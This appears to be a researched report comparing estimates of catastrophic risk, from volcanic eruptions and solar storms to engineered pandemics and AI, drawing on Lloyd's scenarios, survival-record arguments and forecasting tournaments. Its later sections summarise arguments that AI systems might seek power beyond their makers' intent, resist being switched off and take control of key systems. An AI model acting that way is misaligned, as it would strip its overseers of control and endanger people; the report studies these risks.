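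Each of these bans came when the world had enough food. After a large eruption, some of the main rice exporters might lose part of their own harvests, which would give them a stronger reason to stop selling. People in poor countries that import much of their food would be in the most danger, even if the world's total harvest fell only modestly. Export bans are therefore a more plausible way for an eruption to cause mass deaths than a shortage of computer chips.

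Recent supply shocks have disrupted industry to different degrees. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea roughly halved traffic through the Suez Canal in 2024, and most container lines were still sailing round Africa in 2025. Voyages took longer and freight cost more, but Europe still received its goods. In April 2025 China, which makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, began to require licences to export them. Within two months Ford and Suzuki had paused production of some models. Supplies recovered that summer after China and the United States reached a deal. Mani, Tzachor and Cole are right that a disruption in one place can quickly stop factories on other continents. China could restore its exports by issuing licences, but a chip company with ruined factories would have to rebuild them.

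### Where the trillion-dollar figures come from

In October 2026 Italian news sites reported that a great eruption in the next five years could cost $3.6 trillion in its first year and $1.2 trillion afterwards. Zazoom's *Caos climatico con la prossima grande eruzione vulcanica non siamo pronti* (2026) credits a study in *Nature*, but the source is a comment article, *The next massive volcano eruption will cause climate chaos* (2024), which took the figures from the London insurance market Lloyd's. The American broadcaster KEYT also cites Lloyd's for the first-year figure.

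The two figures add up to $4.8 trillion, the top of a range that Lloyd's (2024) published with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. The researchers estimated how far world output would fall below its expected path over five years, at three levels of severity. The mildest leaves five centimetres of ash over the area around the volcano and costs $1.3 trillion. The middle level leaves a metre of ash. The extreme level, modelled on Tambora, leaves two metres of ash and causes a volcanic winter that ruins crops. The probability-weighted average is $1.6 trillion. The extreme case gets the headlines, but it can have no more than about a tenth of the weight because the average is so close to the bottom of the range.

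Much of the estimated damage depends on the volcano's location. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* bases its global figure on a volcano in the United States, with other countries affected only through supply chains. Lloyd's gives Eyjafjallajökull as the precedent for the mildest level, but the loss at that level is about 260 times that of the real eruption because the ash lands on expensive American property. The one in six chance of a sulfur-rich eruption this century is not the probability of the $4.8 trillion loss, because it covers eruptions anywhere in the world.

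In an older study, Mahalingam and colleagues, also at the Cambridge centre, modelled VEI 6 eruptions of Marapi, in Sumatra, and Mount Rainier. They estimated five-year losses of $2.51 trillion and $7.63 trillion, or 0.59 and 1.78 per cent of world output. Besides the closure of air routes, they included ash damage to 3 per cent of Indonesia's buildings and equipment, and worldwide cooling of 1 °C for up to three years, with crop failures and soaring food prices. The estimates therefore do not isolate what a moderate eruption would cost through supply chains. Mani and colleagues cite both figures in support of their pinch points, but mistakenly say that the modelling considered only the closure of air routes, and place the first eruption at Merapi, a different volcano in Java.

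That cooling looks too strong for an average VEI 6 eruption, since in recent simulations it takes more sulfur than Tambora released to reach 1 °C. The frequency also looks too high. Mahalingam's team expect such an eruption at Marapi once in 750 years, and a VEI 6 eruption somewhere in the world about once a century. Marapi would then produce about 13 per cent of all VEI 6 eruptions, although they say its largest eruption in recorded history was only VEI 2. The VEI 6 eruption in the Rainier scenario also costs more than the eruption in Lloyd's extreme case, which is about ten times larger and in the same country. Estimates that disagree this much are useful for stress tests, but not as forecasts.

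Lloyd's has published similar scenarios for other disasters. The figures come from Insurance Journal (2023) for a food and water shock, Lloyd's (2024) for a pandemic, and *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* (Delaney, 2025) for a solar storm.

| Scenario | Average loss over five years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | $1.6 trillion | $1.3–4.8 trillion |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $1.2–9.1 trillion |
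| Food and water shock from extreme weather | $5 trillion | $3–17.6 trillion |
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $7.3–41.7 trillion |

According to the University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice', say experts*, Cassidy and Mani expect losses from a very large eruption to be comparable to those from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lloyd's, however, estimates that a pandemic would cost over eight times as much as a volcanic eruption, both on average and in the worst case. Its volcano estimate may be too low, because the extreme case includes worldwide crop failures but costs less than the average food and water shock.

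None of these figures includes deaths. Lloyd's defines economic loss as lost output, and the poorest people produce little that this measure records. If a famine killed 100 million people who each produced $1,000 a year, the direct loss would be only about 0.1 per cent of world output. A planner who ranks risks by lost output could therefore overlook such a famine.

Mahalingam's team also leave out some of the most likely ways for losses to grow. They assume that markets react rationally and that technology rebalances food supply and demand from the third year, and they do not model a second disaster during the recovery or the larger eruptions that they acknowledge could happen. These choices would tend to make the estimates too low, while the strong cooling and high frequency they assume make them too high.

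### Solar storms

Solar storms are the clearest case of modern technology making a natural hazard dangerous. These bursts of radiation, particles and magnetic field from the Sun barely harmed anyone before people built electrical networks. The Carrington Event of 1859 disrupted telegraphs. Stronger particle storms in 775 and 994 left traces in tree rings but caused no known damage to society.

A geomagnetic storm like the Carrington storm of 1859 could now send surges through long power lines and shut down the grid. Mani and colleagues describe how the failure could spread to water, food supplies and hospitals, while damage to satellites could also disrupt transport and trade. A weaker storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in 1989. Three research groups have estimated that a Carrington-sized storm occurs on average once every 100, 150 or 500 years, which gives a 63, 49 or 18 per cent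 chance of at least one in a century. Even the 18 per cent figure is more than double the chance of an M7 eruption.

Preparation could prevent much of the damage from a solar storm. Observers can detect the eruption on the Sun before the storm reaches the Earth, so operators could temporarily switch off vulnerable parts of the grid. Lloyd's average loss estimate of $2.4 trillion is under a fifth of its figure for a pandemic, and no published study has shown that such a storm would bring down civilisation. A solar storm would not cool the climate or directly ruin a harvest, so its death toll would depend mainly on how long the power stayed off.

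### Money, famine and extinction

Dependence on trade raises the economic cost of an eruption. Even a small one cost billions in 2010, and a larger eruption near a rich city or an irreplaceable factory could plausibly cost trillions. Rankings of risks by economic loss should therefore include eruptions well below M7 and consider their location as carefully as their size.

Dependence on supply chains could raise or lower the number of famine deaths. If harvests fail in some regions and exporters keep selling, trade should save many people whom an eruption like Tambora's would have killed in 1816. If the main exporters close their borders, or many regions lose their harvests together, countries that rely on imports could do worse than they would have done two centuries ago. A planner could estimate the deaths twice, once with food trade working and once with the main exporters closed, and report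 both. Multiplying Tambora's death toll by some factor for modern fragility would hide the most important assumption, which is whether trade continues.

The effect of dependence on the risk of collapse is harder to judge. Dependence probably makes collapse more likely after a very large eruption, because losing trade and industry is part of what collapse means. But recent shocks mostly hit one system at a time or left the world enough food, so they are a poor guide to a cold spell that damages harvests, ports and power supplies together.

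Dependence on trade has not been proven to make human extinction more likely. If trade stopped, the people who rely on it most would suffer most, while many subsistence farmers would lose much less. An eruption could therefore kill far more people in a connected world than in a less connected one and still leave millions alive. Until someone shows how supply chain failures would kill people who hardly use supply chains, estimates of the extinction risk from an eruption should be based on the cooling and its effect on food, with no extra multiplier for trade.

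## What humanity's survival so far says about natural risks

Estimates of an eruption's death toll depend on uncertain models of cooling, harvests and trade. For extinction, the worst outcome, there is a check that needs none of them. The argument goes like this:

- Humans have existed for about 200,000 years.
- Eruptions, asteroid impacts, diseases and other natural hazards threatened them throughout, at a roughly constant rate.
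- None of these hazards wiped them out.
- So the chance that one will do so in any given year is small.

If natural hazards had a one in 10,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million. We could have been that lucky, but a lower rate explains our survival far better. This argument also covers unknown hazards, which we would miss if we only added up the known ones.

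### A best guess from a record with no extinctions

Statisticians have several formulas for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Baum uses

P = 1/(3n)

where n is the number of years without an extinction. With n = 200,000, P is about 1.7 in a million a year, or one in 6,000 a century. The 3 is a convention, and a similar published formula has 2.5 instead, which gives 2 in a million. A species that really faced a yearly risk of 1.7 in a million would have a 72 per cent chance of lasting as long as we have, so the estimate fits the record comfortably.

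Baum also applies the formula to nuclear weapons. The 77 years from 1945 to 2022 give a yearly chance of extinction of about 4 in 1,000, roughly 2,600 times the figure for natural risks. Taken literally, that means a 35 per cent chance within a century.

The nuclear figure of 4 in 1,000 should not be taken literally, because the formula's only input is the length of the record. It gives the same figure for the microwave oven, which also dates from 1945. If humanity is still here in 2099, the nuclear figure will have halved, even if no warheads have been dismantled. A record of 77 years is also compatible with a wide range of risks. A yearly risk of 3 per cent would leave a one in ten chance of surviving that long, and a yearly risk of one in a billion would make survival nearly certain. The figure is high mostly because the record is short. Evidence about the danger itself has to come from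 other sources, such as the size of the arsenals and the history of near misses.

### An upper limit

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the natural extinction risk instead of a best estimate. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil histories of many kinds of organism fairly well and makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). They compared each possible rate with a very low rate of one in 100 million a year, at which survival is almost certain, and looked for the rates that make our survival much less likely.

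To find the rate at which survival has only a chance L, solve e^(−μt) = L, which gives

μ = ln(1/L)/t

For L = 0.1 and t = 200,000, this is 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about one in 87,000 a year. The team repeated the calculation for stricter values of L and for earlier starting points.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that makes survival 10 times less likely | Yearly rate that makes survival a million times less likely |
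|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

The last row, though often quoted, is weaker evidence about our own species than it looks, because a genus can survive the loss of a species, as ours did when *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* died out. The 200,000-year row is safer to use in a ranking. Under the looser standard of evidence, its figure is one in 87,000 a year, or about one in 870 a century, for all natural hazards together.

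The probability that the true rate is below the limit depends on what else one knows, so "ten times less likely" does not mean that this probability is 90 per cent. Someone with strong independent evidence of a high rate could reasonably still believe the rate is high.

The paper also checks its limits against the frequency of known catastrophes. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava linked to several mass extinctions, occur about once in 32 million. Both are far too rare to conflict with any of the limits. Super-eruptions occur once in 17,000 years. That rate is slightly below the paper's most cautious limit of one in 14,000 per year, although the paper says it is above it. The rate is five times the limit of one in 87,000, so if that limit is right, most super-eruptions cannot have been capable of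 killing everyone.

Our survival also limits how deadly super-eruptions are likely to be. At the rate Rougier's team estimated, one every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about 12. If each had a chance q of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be roughly e^(−12q), which falls to one in ten when q is about 0.2. Survival alone therefore rules out only a chance above about one in five per super-eruption, and it rules out less if super-eruptions are rarer than estimated. Evidence from cooling and archaeology suggests the chance is much lower.

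### Can survivors trust their own record?

Any species that can study its past will find that it has survived so far, however dangerous its world. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warned that the Earth's long survival can therefore give "a false sense of security". They tried to avoid this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters often sterilised regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they estimated that such disasters happen no more than about once per billion years.

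A published reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objects that the method works only for disasters that could also have stopped the planet from forming. The dispute matters little for volcanoes, because Tegmark and Bostrom exclude natural disasters that leave a planet habitable.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that could have prevented observers from existing, and applies this argument to volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts.

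Snyder-Beattie's team tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before they could examine their own past, and they modelled the timing of that step in four ways. In the simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. However slow that rate is, the limit loosens only from one in 87,000 to about one in 53,000.

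The survivorship bias is small because survivors in a very dangerous world would have had to develop science quickly. Suppose that natural hazards typically ended a species after 1,000 years, and that science typically took a million years to develop. The rare species that developed science before going extinct would usually have done so within about 1,000 years, but humans have existed for far longer than that.

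The bias becomes severe only if science cannot develop early. If it always takes 200,000 years, every scientist will find that humanity has survived at least that long, so the length of that survival is not evidence about the risk of extinction. The team thinks this implausible because it leaves no room for chance. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

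Making tools is very different from doing science, so this evidence is indirect. But if science needs a long warm period like the present one, it might also have arisen in the previous one, which humans lived through and which ended about 115,000 years ago. If science could have arisen 120,000 years ago at the earliest, only the years since then count as evidence, and the upper limit on the annual risk of natural extinction rises to about one in 52,000.

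Evidence from other species avoids this bias, because scientists would exist whether or not those species had survived. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species faces a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.8 in a million. Species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 970,000 years on average, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a yearly risk of roughly one in a million. Both figures are close to Baum's 1.7 in a million. Most great apes also show no sign of a population crash around the time of Toba, so our ancestors probably didn't survive it through unusual luck.

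Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. He imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would still have been around if humanity had died out. He says she and a human with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, because the human learns nothing more about eruptions from being human.

He also reworks an example from Ćirković and colleagues. Suppose there is a one in two chance of an eruption in each period, and nine out of ten eruptions kill everyone. The survivors will mostly be those who had few eruptions, and they will find one in about 11 periods, so their record understates the true rate 5.5 times. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. Only about 0.25 per cent of such worlds would survive ten periods, compared with 43 per cent of worlds in which the true rate is one in 11. A long record with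 few eruptions is therefore good evidence that eruptions are rare. If the deadliness of eruptions is known, the chance of finding k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the true chance per period. This is highest when p = k/n, the frequency in the record, so the two effects cancel.

Thomas finds the same mistake in the correction by Snyder-Beattie's team. The team takes it for granted that humans became observers and considers only the remaining evidence, but surviving long enough to become observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, he gets the original limits again. An earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded that the simple estimate is probably sound.

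Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Thomas says that part of his case rests on a contested view. Planners don't have to settle the matter, because the correction changes the limit by less than a factor of two if science could have arrived early.

### What the record leaves out

Baum accepts that a natural hazard is unlikely to cause extinction if it is as deadly now as it was for our ancestors, but he doubts that we can infer much about present risk from this.

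One limitation of the survival record is that it covers only extinction. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and industrial civilisation about 200. Applying Baum's formula to the collapse of industrial civilisation gives a probability of one in 600 a year, or 15 per cent a century, which is as uninformative as the nuclear figure. If collapse is nearly as bad as extinction, so that its weight w(c) is high, the survival argument leaves out much of the risk that matters.

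Baum also objects to the assumption that humanity's vulnerability has stayed constant. This is a serious gap, because we could not detect a recent change from our survival alone. If modern conditions had raised the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards to one in 1,000 from 1800 onwards, humanity would still have had an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2026. Snyder-Beattie's team shows that the method works even if the rate varies, but it then limits only the average rate over the whole 200,000 years, of which the industrial era is about a thousandth.

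Some hazards have clearly become more dangerous, as solar storms did when power grids spread. Baum, drawing on work by David Manheim, notes that a lethal disease might once have killed an isolated group and left no trace, but could now spread around the world. He also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere and set off some kind of military reaction. None led to war, but a blast that Stone Age people would have ignored could now be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

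Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. By their calculation, anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times under their tightest limit. Most of that risk would then come from human-made conditions.

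Part of the disagreement is therefore about labels. Snyder-Beattie's team can classify any excess risk as human-caused, while Baum would consider dropping the distinction between natural and human-caused risk. A planner deciding whether to prepare for pandemics or eruptions needs to know the total risk from each, however it is classified.

Modern life can do less to raise the extinction risk from eruptions, because cities and shipping lanes cannot make volcanoes erupt more often. Even if every super-eruption now killed everyone, the risk would be 0.6 per cent a century. That would fit the survival record only if modern conditions had made super-eruptions at least five times deadlier than they were for our ancestors. Smaller eruptions are more common, but at Rougier's rate our species has already survived about 170 eruptions of M7 or above.

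### Is humanity harder to wipe out now?

The best reply to Baum is that modern conditions should make extinction less likely. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?* points out that humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal, from deserts to tundra to remote islands, so a disaster that ruins one habitat spares others. The size of the population also helps. If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people today, about 8 million would remain, probably at least as many as were alive when farming began. Snyder-Beattie's team adds that humans can eat almost anything, which also makes a species less vulnerable. Technology helps with particular hazards, for example by making it possible to search for large asteroids.

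This argument is convincing for eruptions. To kill everyone, an eruption would have to make every inhabited region unliveable for years, but cooling and drought vary from place to place. Survivors would also have tools, stored food and knowledge that early humans lacked. Baum himself agrees that humanity's larger population and wider spread may have reduced some risks.

The reply is weaker for disease, because travel spreads infection even across a widely scattered population, though remote islands might escape. It also assumes that survivors could feed themselves. Few people today could live by foraging, and they would find less to hunt, since humans now outweigh all wild mammals combined. Baum imagines a future with no subsistence farmers, in which survivors who had to farm to live would not know how. The world is a long way from that, but such a change could make extinction more likely.

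None of this helps much with lesser harms. A disaster that left 8 million people alive would have killed nearly 8 billion.

### What a planner can take from the survival record

One in 870 per century is a reasonable upper bound on the risk of human extinction from all natural hazards combined, and the true risk is probably several times lower. Anyone who thinks eruptions alone pose a greater risk has to explain what has changed since the Stone Age. This is a strong case for ranking volcanoes low among extinction risks.

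Humanity's survival does not set a similar upper limit on the risk of a global catastrophe. The Black Death killed more than a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. One such event in 2,000 years would suggest a risk of about 5 per cent a century, though a single case is weak evidence and medicine has improved since. The Black Death was also a pandemic, and no recorded eruption has come close to its death toll.

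The survival record also does not show that engineered risks are greater than natural ones, because it only puts an upper limit on natural risk and nobody has measured engineered risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues attempt a rough comparison using John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But 1962 was an exceptional year, and the one in 1,000 figure is an assumption. At one in 10,000, the risk would fall below that limit.

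## Estimating the probability of engineered catastrophes

Engineered catastrophes, unlike volcanic eruptions, have almost no past record from which to estimate their frequency. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, in August 1945. Nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen ever caused an epidemic, and no AI system has caused a disaster close to the scale of the Tambora eruption. A longer record would also help less than it does with volcanoes, because the danger keeps changing. Volcanoes behave much as they did 50,000 years ago, so old ash deposits are good evidence about eruptions in the next century. Arsenals, laboratory methods and AI systems can change greatly within a decade, which is one reason the 1/(3n) formula is of so little use for estimating the risk from nuclear weapons.

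Planners estimate the probability of engineered catastrophes using near misses, models that split a disaster into steps, individual experts' estimates, and forecasting tournaments. All four methods rely on judgement where geologists can count past events, though some make that judgement easier to inspect.

### Near misses and chains of steps

Near misses add cases to a record that would otherwise be almost empty. Suppose historians agreed that there had been ten nuclear near misses in 80 years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a war, the chance of a war in the next century would be about 12 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be about 71 per cent. Historians can count near misses in the archives, but the estimate depends mostly on the chance of escalation, which nobody can observe. Governments also keep some incidents secret. A false alarm that officers caught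 within minutes might be evidence that the system is fragile or that its safeguards work.

Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reports that forecasters of biological risk disagreed about whether to count suspected laboratory escapes or only confirmed ones, and attempted biological attacks or only successful ones. Most counted only events that met the question's full definition, which gave them a base rate of zero for most kinds of attack. The main exception was Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

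A model of steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems able to plan strategically will seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Hadshar, also writing with the institute, gives the four steps of his estimate for 2070:

- such systems become possible and affordable to build (65 per cent);
- people have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent);
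- safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use (40 per cent);
- some systems in use do seek power and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Splitting the estimate into four steps lets a critic accept three of the probabilities and dispute the fourth. However, small differences compound. Raising every step by ten percentage points gives an overall probability of 25 per cent, and lowering every step by ten gives 6 per cent. The estimate also leaves out any route to disaster that its author did not think of.

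Carlsmith estimates a 14 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar loss and about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. Hadshar's comparison table puts the 14 per cent in the row for events that kill over a tenth of humanity, and only a footnote explains the difference.

### Ord's table

The best-known expert estimates are the ones Toby Ord published in *The Precipice*. They give the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. These are the entries that matter most for a comparison with volcanoes:

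| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the natural total, so the two figures are the same after rounding. Unaligned AI means AI whose goals conflict with human interests. The overall total also includes an allowance of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers.

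Ord could check his estimates for natural risks against humanity's survival record and the frequency of eruptions and impacts. He kept his estimate for nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 partly because nobody knew of a scientific mechanism by which a war with present arsenals would cause human extinction. Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction* explains his AI figure as the product of two numbers: a 50 per cent chance that AI smarter than humans arrives this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future. His pandemic figure is a best guess that reflects his worries about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, the growing number of people able to do it, and the record of laboratory escapes.

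Ord's estimates are one careful person's opinions, and he presents them that way. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". An estimate of 1 in 30 therefore means he thinks the risk is closer to 1 in 30 than to 1 in 3 or 1 in 300.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four largest risks and said that none had moved very far, but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of expected warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, would expire in February 2026. A foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn.

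For pandemics and AI, Ord saw large changes but no clear direction. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI companies were racing one another, while governments had begun to take the risk seriously. He also took some comfort from the fact that language models, which learn from human writing, are not inherently agents that pursue goals. That is less reassuring now that developers build agents out of them. OpenAI (2026) describes its "dots" as always-on agents. The first number in Ord's AI calculation, the probability of smarter-than-human AI this century, has probably risen too. Someone who now thinks such AI is nearly certain, and keeps his second number, would get about 1 in 5.

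### The 2022 tournament

A tournament collects forecasts from many people instead of relying on one, and gives them reasons to think hard. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest one on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts made forecasts, explained them, and argued in teams. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

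Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. People who are good at this also tend to be better at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting decades ahead.

The table gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 from Hadshar, Williams and the institute's results. Catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts in each row specialize in that danger.

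| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | – |
| Both kinds of pathogen | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The median expert also gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds in four months of argument.

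Forecasters rank engineered risks differently. Superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The specialists lean toward Ord's ranking, but only seven biological experts answered the final survey. The superforecasters' probabilities for separate causes of extinction add up to less than half of their estimate for extinction overall, partly because medians need not sum to the overall median and partly, perhaps, because people handle tiny probabilities badly.

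Both groups' estimates have weaknesses. The organisers recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, which probably attracted people who were already worried, and about half of the experts dropped out. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within two years. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may reflect people's general sense of how dangerous the world is.

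Question wording also affected the public's estimates in a related survey, where people asked for odds gave answers about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters but had not tested this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

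The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no visible relation to a person's views on long-run risk. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's figures for 2100 as a whole, but they suggest that the superforecasters' 2022 figures for AI were based on a forecast of AI progress that was too slow.

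### Forecasts from 2026 and why they differ

For AI, the most recent large set of forecasts comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. The panel considered two worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances that AI directly causes a catastrophe, again one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years:

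| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent. A planner who wants a single figure has to judge how likely each world is, and that judgement could change the figure fivefold.

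Most of the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' extinction estimates concerns what would happen once powerful AI exists, rather than how soon it will arrive. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' estimate had been about nine times the superforecasters', and was still six times as high under this assumption.

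Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Worried participants replied that AI could use biological or nuclear weapons, might resist being switched off, and would gain control of important systems because handing them over is efficient. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people from the two camps. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, so almost none of the participants would have agreed with an average of the two.

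### Testing whether AI helps people make pathogens

Engineered pathogens are the only case in which researchers have tested a step of the chain in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

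Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, but those with AI got further through most of the procedures and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

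So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But the trial is a rare check on expert judgement. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, overestimating both the novices' ability and the benefit of AI. Performance on computer-based tasks is also a poor guide to laboratory performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5 to over 17 per cent.

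The developers' own assessments sound more alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the second conclusion relies mostly on tests in which people probe the model and judge its advice.

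These assessments are compatible with the trial, because they concern models about a year newer and the developers set their thresholds to trigger precautions early. OpenAI's threshold is the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the *GPT-5* system card applied the rating in 2025 without definitive evidence that the model had passed that threshold. The trial is better evidence of how much mid-2025 models helped, and the developers' judgements are better evidence that the help has grown. Neither gives the probability of an epidemic, which also requires someone who wants to cause one and can get the materials without being caught.

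Planners have to rely on surveys to estimate the probability of an engineered catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median estimate among the experts was a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

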